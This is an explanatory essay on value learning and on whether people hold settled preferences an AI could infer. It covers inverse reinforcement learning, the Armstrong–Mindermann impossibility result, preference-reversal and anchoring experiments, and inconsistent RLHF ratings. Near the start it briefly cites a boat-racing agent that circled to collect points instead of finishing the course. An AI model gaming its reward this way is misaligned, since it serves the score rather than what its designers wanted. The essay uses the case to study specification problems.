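# Do humans have preferences for AI to learn?

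## What value learning assumes about people

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from evidence, such as their choices or their answers to questions, and then acts on what it has inferred. The alternative is for designers to write the system's goal by hand. Value learning assumes that a person wants something definite and that a machine can work out what it is from what the person does. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have doubted different parts of this assumption for decades.

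### Why infer a goal at all

Some goals are easy to write down. A chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible) trains it to win. Most goals are harder to specify. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, in which a trained agent never finished the course because it earned a higher score by crashing round in circles. The score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted, and it is hard to think of a good one for "clean the table".

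Designers can avoid writing a goal by using imitation learning, in which the system learns what a person does in each situation and does the same, without learning why. That works until the situation changes. If a commuter always turns left at a certain bridge, the system learns to turn left there, but it hasn't learned what to do when the bridge closes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, describes a similar experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, the version trained to imitate failed completely, while the version that had learned a reward developed a new way to crawl.

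An AI trained only to copy a person also copies their mistakes, and its objective doesn't reward doing better than they do. A goal is usually shorter than a full description of the behaviour it leads to, so people can inspect it more easily.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation and is the formal stand-in for what the agent wants. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with observed behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it.

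The control theorist Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in 1964, and economists developed their own in the 1980s. Ng and Russell (2000) brought it into machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They took "observed, optimal behavior" as their data, so they assumed that people already do what is best by their own standards. Even with that assumption, they found that many reward functions fit the same policy. To choose among them, they favoured the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

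Real people make mistakes, so later researchers mostly swapped perfect rationality for noisy rationality: people take better actions more often, but not always. The usual formula is the softmax rule,

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is what the action is worth to the person, counting its immediate reward and the rewards likely to follow. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. The person chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always takes the best available action when $\beta$ is large.

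With two options the rule reduces to something simple enough to work by hand:

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,\bigl(Q(A) - Q(B)\bigr)$$

Suppose someone drives to work by route A on 73% of days and by route B on 27%. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 73/27, is about 1, so $\beta$ times the reward gap is about 1. If $\beta = 1$, the gap is about 1. If $\beta = 2$, the gap is about 0.5, because a more reliable chooser needs only half as strong a preference to choose A as often. Another year of commuting would make the 73% estimate more precise, but it would not separate $\beta$ from the reward gap. The analyst has to get $\beta$ from somewhere else, and choosing a value for it means making a claim about how rational the commuter is.

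Armstrong and Mindermann point out that some ambiguities in a reward function are harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which action is best. Halving the gap between A and B is this kind of rescaling as long as the commuter is equally reliable about everything.

Suppose the same commuter picks café X over café Y 73% of the time, and that route A passes only Y while route B passes only X. If $\beta$ is the same for roads and for coffee, the two gaps are equal and the combined trips tie. If $\beta$ is 2 for roads and 1 for coffee, the gaps are 0.5 for roads and 1 for coffee, so route B wins because its better coffee outweighs its worse road. The separate records of road and café choices are the same in both cases.

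Some IRL researchers treat the 27% of days when the commuter takes B as errors. In the economists' version of the same formula, the commuter makes no errors and takes B on those days for a reason the observer can't see, perhaps an errand. Rawat and Rust show that the two readings lead to the same choice probabilities, so the data fit both equally well.

Neither reading easily accounts for mistakes that consistently go in one direction. A commuter who habitually underestimates the traffic on route A will take it too often, and a system that assumes random error will attribute the extra trips to a preference for A. Rawat and Rust concede that people are not perfect optimisers, since a chess program that beats every human is good evidence of this, and they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are only partly rational.

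### A useful assumption

The assumption can still be useful. Rawat and Rust report that Google researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips and fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters, which improved route quality by 16–24%.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) measured the quality of a recommended route only by whether it exactly matched the route the traveller took. Their baseline, which used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8% of driving trips worldwide. The learned reward function matched 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the team had no worldwide data.

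That is a real improvement in predicting what travellers do, but it is less clear whether the numbers describe what travellers want. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which stood permanently open. Drivers used the road anyway, and the fitted function put a large positive reward on the gated stretch. Drivers presumably had no particular liking for the gate. The reward made up for the error in the map, and it improved the predictions just as a real preference would have. Barnes and colleagues accept that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

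They also compared three models of how drivers choose, which differ in how far ahead drivers weigh up the alternatives. In nine trial metropolitan areas, the models matched 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of trips. Such small differences aren't a problem for route planning, but they give someone who wants to know where drivers go wrong very little help in choosing among the models.

Companies that train chatbots on human comparisons make a similar assumption. They show a person two answers to the same question and record which one the person picks. They then fit a model that scores answers, in which the further one answer scores above the other, the more likely the person is to pick it. This is the softmax rule with two options. The companies use the score as a proxy for what people want from an answer. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated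 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on "preferences" as a substitute.

### Four claims in one

The statement that the commuter prefers route A, and that a machine can learn this, contains four claims. A critic can reject some and accept others.

1. The preference exists before anyone measures it.
2. It stays the same under equivalent descriptions. If the commuter prefers A when told that A is ten minutes faster, the commuter also prefers A when told that B is ten minutes slower.
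3. It helps produce behaviour. The commuter turns towards A partly because of it.
4. Someone can recover it from evidence.

The softmax rule contains the first three assumptions. $Q(s,a)$ has a value before the person chooses, it doesn't depend on how a question is worded, and raising it makes the person more likely to take action $a$. The fourth assumption holds only if the analyst has the right $\beta$ and the right account of the person's errors.

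The second claim is hard to state because it requires a judgement about which descriptions of an option are "equivalent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a dinner guest, Erna. Offered an apple or nothing, she takes nothing. Offered an apple, an orange or nothing, she takes the apple. Erna is polite, and in the first case the apple was the last piece of fruit in the basket. To her, taking the last piece is a different act from taking one of two, so her choices are consistent. Whether two descriptions pick out the same option therefore depends on what the person cares about, which the system was supposed to learn.

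### What a preference might be

How plausible the four claims are depends on what a preference is. On the everyday account, it is a state of mind that partly causes people's choices. One reason to favour this account is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as winning a lottery. Another is that many choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. For example, a commuter who takes route B in the false belief that route A is closed still prefers A. If preferences are mental states, all four claims are factual claims about the mind, and any of them could be false.

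In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice instead of by a mental state. On this view, "she prefers A to B" means roughly that she picks A when B is also available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists have not gone as far as Samuelson, though some still insist that preferences only capture patterns of choice and do not cause them. If a preference is only a summary of choices, Claim 4 is easy to defend, but Claim 3 must be given up, because a summary of choices cannot cause those choices.

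Value learning needs more than a definition of preference as whatever a person chooses. Under that definition, no choice can be a mistake, so a system meant to help people choose better has no standard for what counts as better. The definition also gives the system no guidance in situations where nobody has chosen yet.

A third account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a thing really has beliefs and desires if and only if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. One assumes that the thing is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

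IRL looks a lot like an algorithmic version of Dennett's intentional stance, since both assume that a person is approximately rational and infer the goal that makes sense of their behaviour. On Dennett's account, preferences are real but can be indefinite. When two interpretations predict a person's behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right. The commuter's preference for route A has a true strength on the mental-state account, even though the trips fail to reveal it, but on Dennett's account there may be no answer to whether the gap is 1 or 0.5.

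Eliminativism about preferences is more radical than any of these. It is the view that people have nothing that the word "preference" refers to, so claims about their preferences are false, not just imprecise. A milder complaint is that "preference" lumps together cravings, habits and considered judgements, and a designer could respond by modelling each of those separately. Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* illustrate the difference. Eliminativists think preferences are like demons, which turned out not to exist and correspond to nothing in modern accounts of mental illness. Someone making the milder complaint thinks preferences are like weeds, which do exist but form a category botanists have no use for, because it groups unrelated plants.

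The best-known argument for eliminativism is about beliefs and desires in general. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argues that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is an empirical theory of behaviour, and a poor one. He says it explains almost nothing about sleep, learning, memory or mental illness, has barely improved in twenty-five centuries, and uses categories that show no sign of fitting those of neuroscience. He compares it to alchemy just before modern chemistry. He concludes that the theory is a serious candidate for elimination, which is a weaker claim than that it is false. The argument also has less force against preferences than against the theory as a whole, because people don't use preferences to explain things like sleep.

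The three doubts about value learning challenge different claims on the list. Armstrong and Mindermann deny claim 4. They argue that behaviour cannot separate what people want from how badly they pursue it, even for an observer who favours simple explanations. Their argument doesn't challenge the other three claims. The second doubt is that people often form preferences only when someone asks. It challenges claims 1 and 2, and the evidence for it includes people who reverse their choices when the form of the question changes and annotators who give inconsistent ratings. It is compatible with claim 3, because a preference formed on the spot can still drive the choice that follows. Eliminativists deny claims 1 and 3 outright, and if they are right, the preferences that claims 2 and 4 describe don't exist.

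## Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Sam locks the biscuits away every morning, but eats them later in the day whenever they are within reach. This behaviour fits someone who wants to eat fewer biscuits and has trouble resisting them, which is what most people would guess. It also fits someone who wants to eat more biscuits and locks them away by mistake every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that watching Sam for longer cannot settle which explanation is right. They also argued that favouring simple explanations doesn't settle it, but they proved only part of that.

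### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two objects. One is the reward function $R$, whose values here lie between −1 and 1. The other is the planner $p$, the process that turns what the person wants into behaviour, biases included. If $\pi$ is the person's policy, then

$$p(R) = \pi$$

A decomposition of the policy $\pi$ is a planner and a reward function $R$ that together produce it. An AI built to help Sam needs $R$, but it only sees $\pi$.

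The setup favours the AI by assuming it already knows what Sam would do in every possible situation, so further observation would teach it nothing. If Sam were perfectly rational, watching Sam in enough different environments would determine Sam's reward, apart from harmless rescalings. But this doesn't work when the observer doesn't know how rational Sam is.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. That planner turns a love of biscuits, a hatred of biscuits or a passion for stamps into exactly Sam's behaviour. The same gap appears in terms of probability. To work out how likely Sam's behaviour is under a given reward, one has to average over planners:

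$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

Here $P(p)$ is how probable each planner is before anyone looks at the behaviour, and the behaviour can't supply that number.

An AI might still hope to find a safe compromise between the possible rewards. The paper measures the cost of a compromise by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the AI's policy earns. Write $\sigma$ for the AI's policy. Then, for every $\sigma$,

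$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\sigma',\,R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma', R)$$

Whatever the AI does, under some reward function its choice is at least half as bad as the worst one it could have made. This follows from comparing any reward function with its exact opposite. Whatever the AI gains under one, it loses under the other, so its two regrets (how far it falls short of the best result under each) add up to the gap between the best and worst results. At least one regret must therefore be half that gap or more.

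Suppose the AI must decide whether to give Sam a biscuit whose value to Sam, $v$, is somewhere between −1 and 1. Giving it and withholding it each risk a regret of 1. Tossing a coin lowers the worst expected regret to 0.5, the lowest possible.

The bound came from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought that adapting the bound to preferences had taken little work, and considered the result about simplicity the main contribution.

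### Adding Occam's razor

A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, and Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, is meant to eliminate contrived theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the object in question. For example, a short program can print "01" a million times, but a program that prints the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the record itself.

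However, some absurd decompositions are also short. The first three rows below apply what the paper calls degenerate decompositions to Sam. The fourth is the sensible decomposition, and the fifth is its exact opposite.

| What Sam wants | How Sam plans | What an AI maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every action is worth 0 | Follows the routine whatever the reward | Anything, since every result scores the same |
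| To do what Sam already does: each usual action is worth 1 and any other 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Preserve all Sam's habits, including the eating |
| To avoid what Sam already does: each usual action is worth −1 and any other 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Get Sam to leave the biscuits out in the morning and refuse them later |
| To eat fewer biscuits | Plans well in the morning and gives in when biscuits are near | Help keep biscuits out of reach |
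| To eat more biscuits | Plans badly in the morning and does well when biscuits are near | Keep Sam supplied with biscuits |

The fifth row reverses both the reward and the planner from the fourth. Given any reward, the reversed planner $-p$ does what $p$ would do with the opposite reward, so the two reversals cancel out: $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. Sam's behaviour stays the same, but the lock now counts as the mistake and the eating as the success.

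A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes a similar argument about coffee and heroin. People would like an AI to recognise that someone who drinks coffee every morning may want to drink less. But an AI could use the same reasoning to conclude that people want heroin and abstain by mistake, since someone who tried it would then act as if they wanted it.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that each degenerate decomposition of Sam's policy is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest decomposition (Proposition 7). Running the shortest decomposition's planner on its reward outputs the policy, and a few more instructions, such as "output this policy whatever the reward", turn the policy into any of the degenerate decompositions. The constant $c$ is the length of these extra instructions. By the same reasoning, the sensible decomposition and its opposite, in the last two rows,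 differ in length by at most $c$, because reversing a planner and a reward takes only a few instructions (Proposition 8).

Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which $c$ is small. Otherwise, someone could design a language that writes the sensible decomposition as a single symbol and makes everything else very long. The same NIPS reviewer, commenting on the submitted draft, objected that $c$ could be large and asked for an upper limit. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones still doesn't single out the sensible decomposition, because "follow the routine" runs about as fast as the routine itself.

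Neither proposition shows that the sensible decomposition is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as Conjecture 9 and give reasons for it, but no proof. One reason is that a sensible account of Sam has to specify in detail how biased Sam is in every situation. Another is that people disagree about what is rational. They cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants gave different answers about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

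### What "comparable complexity" allows

Two explanations of similar length can have very different probabilities. The usual way to apply Occam's razor gives an explanation of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so an explanation 10 bits longer than another is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times less likely. The sensible decomposition would have 99.6% of the weight among the five rows if the other four were each 10 bits longer.

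So the two propositions don't prove that Occam's razor fails unless the conjecture is true or the differences in length are tiny. The difference may well be tiny between the sensible decomposition and its opposite, since "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are about equally long instructions. A difference of 3 bits gives odds of only 8 to 1, which is not much protection against an AI that keeps offering biscuits to someone who is trying to give them up.

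There are also far more than four rivals. A couple of extra bits of information would exclude the three degenerate rows, but similar decompositions would replace them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. A decomposition can meet this requirement by mixing degenerate ones. For example, it could say that on weekdays Sam wants nothing and follows the routine, and at weekends Sam loves doing whatever Sam does. A thousand rivals like this, each 10 bits longer than the sensible decomposition, would together have about as much weight as the sensible one. If designers kept excluding rivals until only the sensible one was left, they would in effect have written it by hand.

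### The comparison with physics

One reply to the paper is that its argument proves too much, since it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by splitting it into initial conditions and laws, and that split has absurd versions too. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law that this exact history happens, or they could be the entire history, with laws that do nothing. Both versions are only slightly longer than the shortest way of producing the history, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

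A defender of the razor can say that the true laws and conditions are the shortest way to produce the history, because the absurd versions contain them and add a wrapper. The same might be true of people. Perhaps the shortest program for Sam's behaviour starts with a wish to eat fewer biscuits and runs it through a planner with weak self-control. "Sam just follows the routine" would then take a slightly longer program, because it needs the wish and the planner to generate the routine. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is that the sensible decomposition is the shortest way to generate the policy. It is consistent with Proposition 7. It also weakens the argument from detail, because even a very complicated decomposition can be the shortest available if the behaviour is complicated too.

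*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a reason why theories that make the same predictions can be interchangeable in physics but not when an AI is learning preferences. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts makes the same predictions as general relativity, so a physicist could use either. The fourth and fifth rows of the table also predict the same behaviour, but an AI would hide the biscuits if it acted on one and hand them out if it acted on the other.

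The contrast is only partial, because physicists also need the right split between laws and initial conditions when they ask what would have happened had those conditions been different. If the only law is that this exact history happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, and the answers are useless.

A better answer to the physics comparison comes from *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, which argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy does. The sensible decomposition generates both Sam's behaviour and a verdict on whether each action was a mistake and how bad it was. The degenerate decompositions generate only trivial verdicts. Under the first two, Sam never makes a mistake, and under the third, every step is an equally bad mistake. A compressed file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures has to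 be longer than a file for one of them. If the verdicts are similarly independent of the behaviour, the sensible decomposition has to be longer than the degenerate ones.

The dispute is therefore about whether a short rule can identify mistakes from behaviour. One candidate is that when people restrict their own later choices, the choice they tried to prevent is the mistake. This rule gives the expected answer for Sam, but the wrong one for someone who blocks a friend's number in anger and is then glad to pick up when the friend calls from another phone. Nobody has found a short rule that works in general. This is some evidence for the conjecture, though for most of history nobody had found short laws of motion either. Even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the opposite decomposition is almost as simple, by Proposition 8.

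### What people say about themselves

Sam might also say, "I wish I could stop eating these." A natural objection to the whole argument is that an AI can use statements like this as evidence to separate Sam's preferences from Sam's mistakes, and that they surely rule out the possibility that Sam wants nothing.

In the formal setup, however, speaking is one more action, and the policy already includes everything Sam would say. Sam could want nothing and still follow a routine that includes complaining about biscuits. To treat the complaint as evidence of a want, the AI must also assume that people usually mean what they say about their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for assumptions like this one, which are about what counts as wanting or as a mistake and cannot come from observation alone.

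The objection still matters in practice, because hardly anyone would dispute that assumption as a rule of thumb. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves observe that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must already share some normative assumptions. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI that understands human concepts well might need little more than to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

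Other assumptions that sound just as harmless also fail. In a discussion of *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, one participant proposed assuming that human values are simple and that people are quite good at fulfilling them. Another replied that assuming simplicity favours the conclusion that people have no preferences. Assuming that Sam is competent does not rule out that conclusion, because if Sam wants nothing, every action Sam takes is optimal.

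### Methods that supply an assumption

The softmax rule, with its random errors, would read Sam's regular eating as a liking for biscuits.

Evans and colleagues replaced random error with specific biases in 2015. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, their method infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward $r$ that is $t$ hours away feels like

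$$\frac{r}{1 + kt}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose a biscuit gives Sam 6 units of pleasure at once and costs 10 units of discomfort four hours later, with $k = 1$. When the biscuit is in reach, the pleasure feels like 6 and the discomfort like 10/5 = 2, so Sam eats it. Six hours earlier, the pleasure feels like 6/7, or about 0.86, and the discomfort like 10/11, or about 0.91, so Sam reaches for the lock. One reward function and one bias explain both habits.

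The formula describes how Sam weighs things in the morning and in the afternoon, but it doesn't identify which habit is the mistake. A designer who wants the AI to favour the morning weighting has to add that separately. The method also depends on the designer having listed the right biases.

In an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Filan (2020) points out that designers could specify exactly how people go wrong if they knew, but they don't. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases and goals at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a draft with the same aim, whose method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent that makes systematic errors. The method assumes that the true planner is close to noisily rational and that the system can learn about planners from examples in which it already knows the reward.

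Assuming that people are nearly rational helps somewhat in separating preferences from mistakes. It can't settle what Sam wants from the two habits alone, because Sam makes one mistake whether the goal is to eat fewer biscuits or more. If Sam also skips dessert and walks past the bakery, the goal of eating more requires several more mistakes and becomes less plausible. But the assumption will mislead an AI about anyone who makes mistakes more often than not in some part of life.

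More recent work tries to limit the damage when the reward remains uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the set of all reward functions that fit the evidence. They point out that most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true reward. Their method chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the set. It also calculates that loss, so designers can see whether the evidence is good enough for their purpose.

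Which rewards belong to the set depends on what we assume about the person. Lazzati and Metelli list several assumptions from earlier work: that the person acts optimally, is noisily rational, or gets a total reward within some amount $t$ of the best possible. Suppose Sam gives up one biscuit by locking it away and later eats another, and let $v$ again be what a biscuit is worth to Sam. Sam's total falls short of the best possible by the size of $v$, because Sam should have eaten the first biscuit if $v$ is positive and skipped the second if $v$ is negative. Under the last assumption, $v$ could therefore be anything between $-t$ and $t$, which limits how much Sam cares about biscuits but doesn't show whether Sam wants them.

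If $t = 0$, the only possible conclusion is that Sam doesn't care about biscuits at all. If $t = 0.2$, the AI can toss a coin to decide whether to offer one, with a worst-case expected loss of 0.1. If $t = 1$, every value is possible and the loss is 0.5, as in the general bound. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no safe answer of this kind. For those problems, designers have to collect more evidence or settle for weaker guarantees.

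All these methods, and the theorem itself, assume that there is a true reward to find. The theorem's model gives Sam a definite reward function from the start, and the proof shows only that Sam's behaviour doesn't reveal it. Sam may still know what Sam wants. An AI that only had to predict Sam could use any row of the table. The problem arises when someone attributes preferences to a person in order to satisfy them, a purpose that *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes from prediction. No theorem about decompositions can show whether Sam had a settled preference about biscuits before anyone asked.

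## Evidence that preferences are made when people are asked

Psychologists can test whether someone has a settled preference by asking about it in two ways. If the person already prefers one thing to another, both answers should show it. Since about 1970, experimenters have found many cases in which the two answers conflict, often in a predictable direction.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as this one:

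- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. In one pair, the safe bet paid $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A student who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

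Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they didn't.

Random slips don't explain it either. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, and slips sometimes flip the answer in either task. Let $a$ be the share of answers that favour the safe bet in both tasks and $d$ the share that favour the long shot in both. Let $b$ be the share that choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and $c$ the share that do the opposite. Whatever the slip rates,

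$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d) - (b+c)}$$

The left side cannot exceed 1/4. The right side was about 0.29 in the first experiment and also above 1/4 in the other two, so no value of $p$ fits. The closest fit is $p = 1/2$, which requires the two kinds of conflict to be equally common, but 42.5% of answers conflicted in the predicted direction and 3.1% in the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price bets differently from how they choose between them. When pricing a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When choosing between two bets, they have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this account. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the bigger loss and 34% when it carried the smaller one, but the losses made no such difference to their prices. The size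 of the winnings affected their prices but not their choices.

The third experiment used real money. Fourteen students made each choice and named each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Six reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic record one student who chose the safe bet and priced it at 400 points all three times, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Because the student's choice and prices conflicted each time, a change of mind between answers does not explain the reversal.

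The experimenters then pressed eleven of the students to resolve the conflict. If necessary, they explained how someone could exploit it by selling the student the long shot at the student's own high price, swapping it for the safe bet, buying the safe bet back at the student's lower price, and starting again. Nine students changed at least one answer, three of them only after hearing about this scheme. The other two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

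The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed possible explanations that would leave economic theory intact, such as weak incentives and confusion, and designed experiments to control for them. The reversals persisted, even with real money at stake.

### Constructed preferences

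Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them, rather than reporting a complete ranking they already have. The way the question is asked helps determine which ranking they produce. His thesis also allows for settled preferences.

A constructed preference also differs from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. The explanations predict different patterns:

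| Explanation | Asking the same question again | Asking an equivalent question in another form |
|---|---|---|
| Settled preference plus noise | Mostly the same answer, with random slips | Mostly the same answer, with random slips |
| Change of mind | A new answer, which then lasts | An answer that matches the new one |
| Non-attitude | An answer unrelated to the first | An answer unrelated to the first |
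| Constructed preference | Often the same answer, because the same features stand out | A different answer, in a predictable direction |

The student in the transcript fits the last row. Other well-known evidence for construction fits it less neatly.

### Anchoring and its replications

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seem to have known which product they preferred, but to have had no settled price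 for either.

Another of their experiments used an unpleasant sound, which has no shop price. After 132 people heard it, some considered whether they would listen again for a suggested payment, then named their own price. The rest named a price straight away. Those who saw a suggestion of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who saw 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap didn't close over nine rounds.

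Later attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Maniadis, Tufano and List (*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*) reran the sound experiment and found a gap about half as large, which they could not distinguish from zero. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, 2013) replied that the new data were too imprecise to rule out an effect even bigger than the original. Larger studies have found less support for anchoring. Li, Weigel and colleagues (replication package for *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, 2024) repeated a different anchoring study that had reported a 31% increase in bids, and found a 3.4% increase with a margin of error that included zero.

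*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2019) may explain the disagreement. Its 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die to produce a price for a bottle of wine, so they could see that the price was random. Those with high rolls then valued the wine at €6.07 and those with low rolls at €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. Across this study and 18 earlier ones, anchoring appeared only where people could have taken the number for a hint about the price. Some people take even their social security number for a hint, as about a third of the participants did in one such study. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds, finds a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when the numbers are random or when people have incentives to answer well.

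Anchoring is weaker evidence than preference reversals that people construct their preferences when asked, because someone who takes a number as a hint about the shop price is using information, perhaps badly. Anchoring is still evidence that many people don't know in advance how much money a thing is worth to them, and look for help when they have to say.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials, or about a quarter when all later suspicions were counted. Some explained their choice by citing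 details that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected, such as the woman's earrings.

The experiment shows that people can invent reasons for a choice without realising it. To learn from Sam's complaints about biscuits, an AI would need to assume that people usually mean what they say about their wants, and the experiment weakens that assumption. It doesn't show that people had no preference when they pointed at the first face. A 2014 follow-up by some of the same researchers comes closer to showing that people construct their preferences. When people chose again between the same two faces, they became more likely to pick the one they had been misled into thinking they chose the first time.

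### Ratings that train chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's ratings and comparisons of answers. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether these ratings and comparisons express preferences before working out how to combine them.

One study looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets, both of which used roughly 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The study used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

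The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests. In four of those pairs, according to the team's own analysis, one request was more harmful than the other, so a gap in the scores can be correct. The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. For these, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

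PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which someone rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classed the 44 repeats with inconsistent scores as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 cases of confusion about the task and 1 real but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, which the team called a non-attitude. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54. The team called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

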